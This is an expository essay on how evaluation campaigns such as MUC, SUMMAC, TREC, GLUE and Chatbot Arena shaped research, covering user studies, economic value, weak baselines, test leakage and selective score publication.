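Spärck Jones found hardly any core in information extraction. In her example, a system has to fill a slot called "reason for incident" for the sentence "Ruritanian Nativists kidnapped the Grandian ambassador, citing Grandian delinquencies". The kidnappers may have chosen the ambassador because he was a Grandian, because he was a conspicuous Grandian, or because he formally represented Grandia. An office that warns Grandian tourists might need the first answer, while one that guards embassies might need the third. An evaluator can't mark either answer wrong without knowing what the record is for. More annotators would not help, because two people can agree completely on what the sentence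 means and still fill the slot differently.

The use also determines how much a mistake matters. In another example, the packaging firm BoxCo is to merge with Bags Inc and enter its Japanese market. A system might report that BoxCo will sell in Japan, or that BoxCo and Bags Inc will. An analyst who receives the report as an alert can work with either version, but in a company database the choice could cause trouble later.

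The organisers of the MUC terrorism task modelled its rules on the needs of an analyst who follows recent attacks. Spärck Jones's claim that the MUC evaluations made no reference to use is therefore too strong for this task. But nobody could tell from the scores whether the templates would have helped that analyst.

Summarizing is even more open-ended. Spärck Jones offers four summaries of a short text reporting that, in tests on a thousand wombats, half preferred shredded wheat and half preferred Rice Krispies. They include "Wombats have no cereal preferences", "Wombats will eat breakfast cereals" and "Huge test on wombats", and she sees no reason to rank one above another without knowing the reader. A zookeeper would probably choose the second of these, and someone investigating animal experiments the third. Evaluators who only ask whether a summary is acceptable assume that its readers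 have the same interests and background as the readers of the original.

She wanted to keep laboratory tests. Some components, such as a program that analyses grammar, have no direct users, so researchers have to test them artificially. But she wanted organisers to specify the intended use in detail, vary it systematically, and bring in real users wherever the technology already worked reasonably well. She expected this to become harder, because people on the web move freely between tasks and one program's output often becomes another's input.

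### SUMMAC

An intrinsic evaluation judges a system's output directly, while an extrinsic one measures how well people perform another task using that output. SUMMAC, which DARPA's Tipster programme held in 1998, applied extrinsic evaluation to automatic summaries. In one task, people decided whether documents were relevant to a topic, and in another they sorted documents into categories. Some worked from the full text and others from a summary.

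NIST's *TIPSTER Text Summarization Evaluation Conference* gives these results for summaries compared with full texts:

| Task | Length of summary | Loss in F-measure | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging relevance | 17% of the text | 5% | 50% |
| Sorting into categories | 10% of the text | 14% | 40% |

Mani, House and colleagues (1999) concluded in *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* that SUMMAC had "established definitively" that automatic summaries are very effective for judging relevance. Neither loss of accuracy was statistically significant, but the test may have been too small to detect a loss of 14% reliably. Whether the time saved is worth such a loss depends on how serious a wrong decision would be.

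Spärck Jones welcomed the attempt but thought these two tasks demanded little of a summary. A few disjointed sentences may be enough to show that a document is about the wrong subject, so a system could do well without writing a readable summary. She also complained that the organisers had not fully described the conditions in which people would use the summaries.

SUMMAC's successor, DUC, planned to keep using both approaches. *Introduction to DUC-2002* (Over and Liggett, 2002) describes a plan that included extrinsic tests, but that year's evaluation was intrinsic. The Pyramid method and ROUGE are also intrinsic, so they don't measure whether a summary helps anyone.

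### Do better scores help people search?

Retrieval researchers could test the connection directly by giving people two systems with different scores. Hersh, Turpin and colleagues did this in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (2000). They first used 14 old TREC topics to look for the best method of weighting words. A version of Okapi, a formula that had done well at TREC, reached an average precision of 0.385, 81% higher than the 0.213 of an older standard method.

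They then gave both methods the same web interface and recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students. Each person searched three new topics with each method, for up to 20 minutes per topic, and tried to find as many different answers as possible. One topic was which countries import Cuban sugar. The score was the share of all known answers that appeared in the documents the person saved.

People found 39% of the answers with Okapi and 33% with the older method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the topic on Cuban sugar. On a topic about falling birth rates, Okapi's average precision was four times the older method's, but people did no better with it.

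On the six new topics, Okapi's lead in average precision was only 17.6%, down from 81%, and people's scores rose by a similar 18.2%. Six topics were too few to establish a gain of that size or to rule it out, so the experiment is weaker evidence against test collections than its reputation suggests. The topic on birth rates does show that a big gain in average precision need not help people with a particular search.

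In *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (2001), Turpin and Hersh tried again with factual questions. According to Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues in *The Good and the Bad System* (2008), the two systems had average precisions of 0.27 and 0.35, but the 24 participants did not answer significantly more questions with the higher-scoring one.

One likely reason is that people compensate for a poor search engine. *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment by Smith and Kantor, who had 36 people search 12 topics each on two versions of a web search engine. One version was normal, and the other showed only results from rank 300 onwards. People were about equally successful with both, but they entered more queries when the results were poor. A test that scores one list of results per topic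 cannot account for these extra queries.

Other researchers created lists of search results to control the quality exactly. In 2005 James Allan and colleagues gave 33 people lists with bpref scores between 0.50 and 0.98. People found significantly more when the score rose from 0.50 to 0.80, or from 0.90 to 0.98, but improvements in the middle of the range made no clear difference. A year later, Turpin and Scholer tested 30 people with lists whose average precision ranged from 0.55 to 0.95. Better lists did not help people find a first relevant document faster, and only slightly increased the number of documents they found in five minutes.

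Al-Maskari and colleagues found a clearer effect. For each of 56 TREC topics, they chose the search engines with the highest and lowest average precision out of three. Fifty-six students then searched eight topics each, four with the better engine and four with the worse one, without knowing which was which. In seven minutes they saved an average of 3.37 relevant documents with the better engine and 2.21 with the worse one. With the better engine, they also entered fewer queries and were more satisfied.

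The effect faded as the engines became more alike. Here the topics are in four groups of 14, from the largest gap in average precision to the smallest:

| Average precision, bad and good engine | Relevant documents saved, bad and good engine | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.47 | 3.16 and 5.00 | Yes |
| 0.04 and 0.19 | 2.18 and 4.08 | Yes |
| 0.07 and 0.12 | 1.87 and 2.49 | Barely |
| 0.02 and 0.03 | 1.61 and 1.98 | No |

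This is good evidence that better results help people, but weaker evidence that better systems do. The "good engine" was whichever of three programs did best on each topic, and nobody can build a search engine that is always the best of the three. The main counts also include only documents that TREC's assessors had accepted. When Al-Maskari and colleagues counted everything the students saved, the good engine still led by 5.31 to 3.96 over all the topics, but the difference was no longer significant in the groups of 14.

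Sanderson and colleagues showed 296 online workers pairs of result lists side by side and asked which they preferred, instead of measuring success. The lists came from 19 runs submitted to a TREC web track. The researchers chose lists of similar quality, and rejected workers who failed a check in which one list was for a different topic. The study cost just under $60.

They scored the lists with several measures, including nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. The majority of workers preferred the list with the higher nDCG in 65% of 247 comparisons and the other list in 27%, and had no preference in the rest. The majority agreed with nDCG in 72% of comparisons where one list had no relevant documents, and in 58% where both had some. When both had some, counting the relevant documents in the top ten predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Some workers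 explained that they had avoided advertising or looked for a particular website, which a relevance judgment does not record.

So people can recognise a better list even when the difference is fairly small. But in a side-by-side comparison they can't reword the query or search for longer, as they do in practice to cope with poor results. Sanderson and colleagues accept that a preference does not show whether someone would complete a task more successfully.

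### What it costs to include people

TREC's organisers did not claim that a test collection represents everything about searching. In *On Test Collections for Adaptive Information Retrieval*, Voorhees (2008) uses Spärck Jones's idea of a core to argue that ranking documents well is necessary for supporting users, but not sufficient. Leaving users out makes techniques easier to compare, because variation among users would obscure the differences. Even without users, scores depend more on the topic than on the system. Voorhees expects that describing the user in only slightly more detail would make experiments either much less sensitive or much more expensive. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees adds that many techniques developed in the laboratory have improved search in practice.

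TREC's interactive track, which ran for nine years, supports her point about cost. The experiment by Hersh and colleagues was part of the 1999 round, in which seven groups each compared two versions of a system on the same six topics. According to NIST, the groups ran between 72 and 216 searches each, for a total of 936. Hersh's sessions lasted three and a half hours each, so 24 people spent a total of 84 hours on a single comparison. With an existing test collection, a researcher can compare dozens of systems on fifty topics without recruiting anyone, and repeat the test the next day.

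That work produced few clear results. The average share of answers that people found ranged from 0.17 on the hardest topic to 0.53 on the easiest, but no group's two versions differed by more than about 0.05. New interfaces from Berkeley and a Melbourne group did slightly worse than the plain ones they were meant to improve on. Six topics are too few to tell whether differences like these are real.

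Comparing the groups was even harder. One group's searchers found 44% of the answers with its better version, while another's found 28%, but the difference could have come from the searchers rather than the software. Robertson, whose team took part for seven years, recalls that it took three or four years to learn this lesson, "somewhat painfully". The track then concentrated on helping each group run a reliable experiment of its own. In the 1999 design, for example, every searcher used both systems, and the order of systems and topics varied between searchers.

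Spärck Jones and Voorhees agree that differences between systems matter less than what the user brings to the search. Spärck Jones (2000), in *Further reflections on TREC*, found that the user's request and its treatment had by far the largest effect on results in the first six conferences. She concluded that researchers should study the user's part in searching, while Voorhees prefers to hold it constant so that the smaller effect of the system can be seen. Voorhees's approach is better for choosing between two ranking formulas, but if the user's part matters most, a better formula can help searchers only to a limited extent. Researchers also have a practical reason to prefer working on formulas. Robertson points out that a doctoral student can do this with TREC's data far more easily than venture "into the jungle of real users".

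## What the competitions did to research

The evaluations made some kinds of research much easier than others, which influenced what researchers worked on as well as how they measured it. It is hard to tell whether this was good for the field, because nobody can observe how it would have developed in the 1990s without them.

### SMART, 1992 to 1998

Scores from different TRECs are not comparable, so a fair test of progress is to run old and new versions of one system on the same topics. Researchers did this with SMART, Cornell University's search system. They ran each year's version from 1992 to 1998 on the tasks of the first seven TRECs.

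*Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop* (Harman and Buckley, 2009) reports that average effectiveness roughly doubled. A search that found three good documents in its first ten results in 1992 would now find about six. Harman and Buckley consider SMART representative because it was consistently one of the better systems and others did about as well.

The developers had been able to study the early topics and judgments, which probably gave the later versions some advantage on the older tasks, but familiarity alone probably doesn't explain a doubling. The result is good evidence that search technology improved while TREC was running, but weaker evidence that TREC caused the improvement, since the growth of the web would have drawn people to search research anyway.

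The improvement had levelled off by the seventh TREC. Many groups had moved on to newer tasks, such as searching across languages, but Harman and Buckley think that differences between topics mattered more. Early techniques, such as better word weights, helped with most topics. Later ones helped with some topics and hurt results on others, which left the average unchanged. At TREC-7, for example, SMART did best on 22 topics when it used the full topic text, on 17 with only the description, and on 11 with only the title.

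In 2003, 28 people from 12 organisations met for a six-week workshop to find out why seven leading systems failed. They examined 45 topics, each of which took 11 to 40 hours of work. For well over half of these topics, they concluded that existing techniques could produce significantly better results, but no system could determine in advance which technique a topic needed.

### What TREC was worth

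In 2008 NIST hired the research institute RTI International to estimate TREC's economic value. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) compared TREC's costs from 1991 to 2009 with its benefits to American researchers. The baseline for comparison was a world in which no government had set up anything similar.

The original plan was to ask each organisation how much money TREC had saved it, but researchers could not say when interviewed, often because they would have done different research without TREC. The survey therefore used contingent valuation, in which people estimate directly what something is worth to them. Economists use this method to value things nobody sells, such as clean air.

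The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount of value to the respondent's organisation. If the answer was yes, it asked again with a larger amount, and if no, with a smaller one. The amount came from a formula:

amount = (M + N × V × P) × X

M is the cost of joining a data consortium, about $200,000 for a company. N is the number of search researchers the respondent could speak for, V is a year's pay and overheads for one of them (about $146,000), and X is the number of years they had used TREC. P is a percentage that started at 50%. For a company with ten researchers and five years' use, the opening amount was therefore:

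(200,000 + 10 × 146,000 × 0.5) × 5 = $4.65 million

A yes raised P to 70% and the amount to about $6.1 million, while a no lowered them to 25% and $2.8 million.

The American respondents reported total benefits of $105 million, which Rowe and colleagues extrapolated to $153 million to include organisations that had not replied. After discounting for time, the benefits came to between $3.35 and $5.07 for every dollar spent.

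These figures are much less certain than they look. The survey went out through TREC's own mailing list and one for retrieval researchers, and 91 of the 93 American respondents had used TREC's test collections. Rowe and colleagues concede that the sample was somewhat biased. About 86% of the reported benefits came from only 28 respondents at private companies. The opening amount may also have influenced the answers, which is a known problem with bidding games.

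The costs are uncertain too. The study's figures exclude the participants' labour, on the grounds that they would have been doing research anyway. The text puts the investment in TREC at $41.7 million, but the table behind the ratios adds up to $29.0 million. Even with the higher figure, the estimated return would be more than two dollars for each dollar spent. The study is good evidence that TREC's users valued it highly, but its estimate of the exact return is unreliable.

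TREC had at least one clear commercial benefit. Around 1994 Eric Brewer, a professor at Berkeley, was looking for search techniques and learned of a formula that William Cooper had published at TREC. According to Hal Varian, later Google's chief economist, Brewer based the search engine Inktomi on it. Varian also thinks TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, because its collections had become much smaller than those of the search companies. The survey's respondents saw more influence, crediting TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. Rowe and colleagues considered this estimate too subjective to include in the dollar totals.

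### Who moved where

The evaluations also brought new people into language processing. *Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky, 2012) traced this in about 13,000 papers from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society. A program grouped words that tend to occur together into 100 topics, and two experts kept and named 73 of them. The researchers then used these topics to follow some 11,000 authors from topic to topic between 1980 and 2008.

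From 1989 to 1994, researchers moved into the subjects of the government evaluations: MUC's templates, speech recognition, and ATIS, a DARPA task in which people asked a computer about flights. Many then moved on to probabilistic methods or to tasks in which a program learns from examples labelled by people. The first of these tasks was name recognition, and its early researchers had worked on MUC.

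Twenty-five of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989 were speech researchers. Sixteen of them stopped publishing in the society's conferences once the evaluations ended, while nine stayed, mostly by switching to work on text. The share of authors who went on publishing from one three-year period to the next rose sharply during the evaluations and fell afterwards, but not to its earlier level.

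Anderson and colleagues conclude that the evaluations caused the influx of speech researchers. This is plausible, since DARPA strongly encouraged the groups it funded to attend joint workshops on speech and text. The evaluations would also explain part of the rise in retention, because researchers funded for a yearly evaluation have something to publish every year.

The evaluations' part in the rise of probabilistic methods is harder to separate from other causes, such as faster computers and more electronic text. But they plausibly contributed, because organisers handed out the training texts with correct answers that learning programs need, and scores gave developers something to optimise. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) likewise credits DARPA with having the authority and money to make common tasks the norm, and with encouraging the shift from symbolic AI to machine learning.

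### Similar systems, similar scores

By MUC-6 in 1995, most extraction systems were cascades of finite-state patterns. One set of patterns marked names, the next grouped words into short phrases, and a later one matched sequences such as a company, a form of the verb "hire" and a person. Each set worked on the output of the one before, and none had to determine the full grammatical structure of a sentence.

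Most of these systems had similar event scores. From MUC-4 to MUC-7, the best F-measure for events stayed between about 50% and 60%, whether the articles concerned terrorism, joint ventures, changes of management or rocket launches. The systems may still have improved, since groups had far less time to prepare for MUC-6 than for MUC-5.

Critics, including MUC's own organisers, worried that the format rewarded shortcuts. A correct slot scores the same however the system filled it. A month before the evaluation, a developer can raise a system's score more by adding patterns for "appoint" and "promote" than by starting on a general method that may take years to work. Grishman and Sundheim note that MUC had largely shaped the research programme in information extraction, so shortcuts that raised MUC scores affected the whole field.

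Search systems had also come to share weaknesses. At the 2003 workshop, the seven systems generally returned different documents for a difficult topic, but their top results all missed the same aspect of it.

### How one score can speed up research and narrow it

A shared score lets researchers settle arguments quickly. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* points out that in most sciences, researchers reach agreement gradually through peer review and citation, weighing several qualities at once. With a shared score, a group can see the same day whether a change has helped, and its rivals can copy the winning method for the next round.

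The same speed discourages methods that start badly. Suppose an established method scores 70% and gains two points a year, while a new one scores 50% and gains eight. The new method will take the lead in the fourth year, but a group that has to show good results every year will probably abandon it after the first.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that this has happened to AI research as a whole. Using interviews and computational analyses, they trace the field's concentration on ever-larger deep learning models to the adoption of benchmarking. They credit this approach with great achievements, but also blame it for slow progress on problems such as explaining what models do and reducing their environmental impact.

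*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises Koch and Peterson's argument, which is based partly on how rapidly support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other methods faded after the boom in deep learning around 2014. They attribute this decline partly to benchmarks that measure little besides accuracy, which deep learning can reliably increase with larger models and more data. If only a record score earns a prestigious publication, they reason, improving a proven method is the safest choice.

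Others credit benchmarks with getting deep learning taken seriously. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning was stigmatized until it produced striking results on ImageNet, an image recognition test that everyone understood. Without such tests, Wilson thinks, researchers might have taken many more years to accept it, or might still not accept it today.

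Wilson's account and Koch and Peterson's are compatible, because a benchmark helps an unpopular method that already works well and harms one that still needs years of development. Narrow benchmarks may not explain why the methods competing with deep learning declined. Deep learning has since succeeded at many things that the benchmarks of 2014 did not measure, so researchers may have dropped the competing methods mainly because those methods were worse.

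### Improvements that don't add up

Researchers keep using the test collections from each TREC for years afterward. By then they have the correct answers, and they choose which older system to compare with their own. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) investigated how this had affected research on ad hoc search.

Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues collected the scores from papers at two leading conferences, one from 1998 to 2008 and the other from 2004 to 2008. They count 108 papers in a shorter account of the survey, *Relative Significance is Insufficient*. Many reported significant improvements, yet scores on TREC's ad hoc collections showed no upward trend over the decade. Very few beat the best automatic run from the original TREC conference, although later researchers had the benefit of hindsight. Scores did keep rising on one web search task from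 2003.

The papers could all report progress because many compared their methods with weak baselines. For example, a new technique might raise a system's average precision on the TREC-7 collection from 0.18 to 0.21, a 17% gain that may well be statistically significant. But Terrier, a free search program, scored 0.248 on that collection, higher than all but four of the results published since its release in 2005.

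Comparing papers was also difficult. Armstrong and colleagues limited their survey to 11 basic collections, but researchers had split and combined these to make 83 different ones.

The survey became well known, and some people cited it as proof that search had stopped improving. *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues, 2016) shows that this goes too far. The best TREC runs had often used the full topic text, while many later papers used only the short title, which gives a system less information. When Kharazmi and colleagues compared short-topic results only with each other, they found that later papers had beaten TREC's best score more than once on every collection they re-examined, and that on two collections most later papers had beaten it.

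But they confirmed that weak baselines were a problem and that researchers were still using them. They took 71 runs from TREC's web track and applied six techniques for making search results more varied. A significant gain on a weak run did not reliably predict a gain on a strong one, and some strong runs got worse. A strong system may already do some of what the new technique adds. They advise comparing a new method with the best existing one.

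### From the entailment challenges to GLUE

Researchers reused the entailment data for even longer. In 2018 a group led from New York University released GLUE, a set of nine language tests with a permanent public leaderboard. For one of them, called RTE, they pooled the pairs from the entailment challenges of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 and reduced the answers to yes or no.

GLUE's website kept the test answers private and limited how often a group could submit. This gave little protection for RTE, because its 3,000 test pairs are the test sets of the four original challenges (800 + 800 + 800 + 600), and the organisers of the first three had released the answers years before.

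Systems overtook GLUE's estimate of human performance within about a year. Its makers replaced it in 2019 with a harder set, SuperGLUE, but kept RTE. Systems passed SuperGLUE's human average of 89.8 in January 2021, and Vega v2, a model from the Chinese company JD, reached 91.3 in 2022. These are some of the accuracies on entailment:

| | Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best system, 2005 | 2005 challenge | about 60% |
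| Best system, 2007 | 2007 challenge | 80% |
| BERT, 2018 | RTE in GLUE | 70% |
| Human estimate | RTE in SuperGLUE | 93.6% |
| Vega v2, 2022 | RTE in SuperGLUE | 96.0% |

RTE scores have risen far too much since 2018 for chance to explain, and language models clearly got much better at such inferences. But top scores are now so close to the maximum that RTE can no longer separate strong models, and developers have largely stopped using it for that. Scores above the human estimate are also hard to interpret when some pairs have more than one reasonable answer.

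### Tuning and leaks

People can retake a permanent test until they get a good score. Suppose a group builds 20 versions of a system, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tries them on the 277 pairs that GLUE provides for development. On a set this small, chance typically moves a score by about 2.4 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 4.5 points too high on average. In practice the versions make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect.

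Small differences on a leaderboard may therefore mean very little. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above scores, cites research in which the winner depended more on the choice of test set than on the method. Changing only the random numbers used in training can also shift scores by more than the gains that papers report.

Tests can leak into the training data of large language models, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where many old test sets are available with their answers. If a model has memorised a fifth of the answers and would get 70% of the other questions right, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76%. This can happen without anyone cheating, and an outsider who cannot inspect the training data may be unable to detect it.

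Given these dangers, permanent benchmarks have worked surprisingly well. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* observes that statisticians advised locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. It calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* adds that nobody fully understands why heavily used tests still rank models reliably. One possible reason is that reuse inflates most systems' scores by similar amounts, which would leave their order intact. That would not protect the ranking if one developer had much better access to the test than the others.

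A yearly evaluation and a permanent leaderboard have nearly opposite strengths:

| | Yearly evaluation | Permanent leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | New each year | The same for years |
| Attempts | A few runs before one deadline | Many, at any time |
| Results published | Every run, at TREC | Often only those the developer chooses |
| Wait for a score | Up to a year | Often minutes |
| Comparison with earlier systems | Difficult | Easy |

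### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, combines fresh questions with a permanent leaderboard. A visitor types in a request, reads answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their direct comparisons.

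Visitors ask new questions every day, so a model cannot rely on memorised answers. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers found no academic laboratory doing the same.

To see how much this could matter, they entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. By the same reasoning, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

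Real versions differ from each other, so the gain can be larger. Two variants of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their results conflict. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Some of any such gain is legitimate, because a developer who tests several versions may find one that is really better. But it is unfair to rivals with a single entry, who do not get this chance.

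Companies also receive the questions that visitors put to their models. The researchers estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. On a test made from similar questions, the version trained with 70% Arena data had a win rate of 49.9%, compared with 23.5% for the version trained with none, but it did little better on other tasks, so it had mostly learned what Arena visitors ask and like.

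Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. The Arena's organisers disputed parts of their analysis. But the test with identical copies does not depend on anyone's motives, because any score based on a limited number of votes will vary by chance.

Some organisations keep their test questions secret to prevent leaks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of such private tests, in which outsiders cannot see some or all of the evaluation and have to trust whoever runs it. Singh and colleagues instead want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. TREC already publishes every score.
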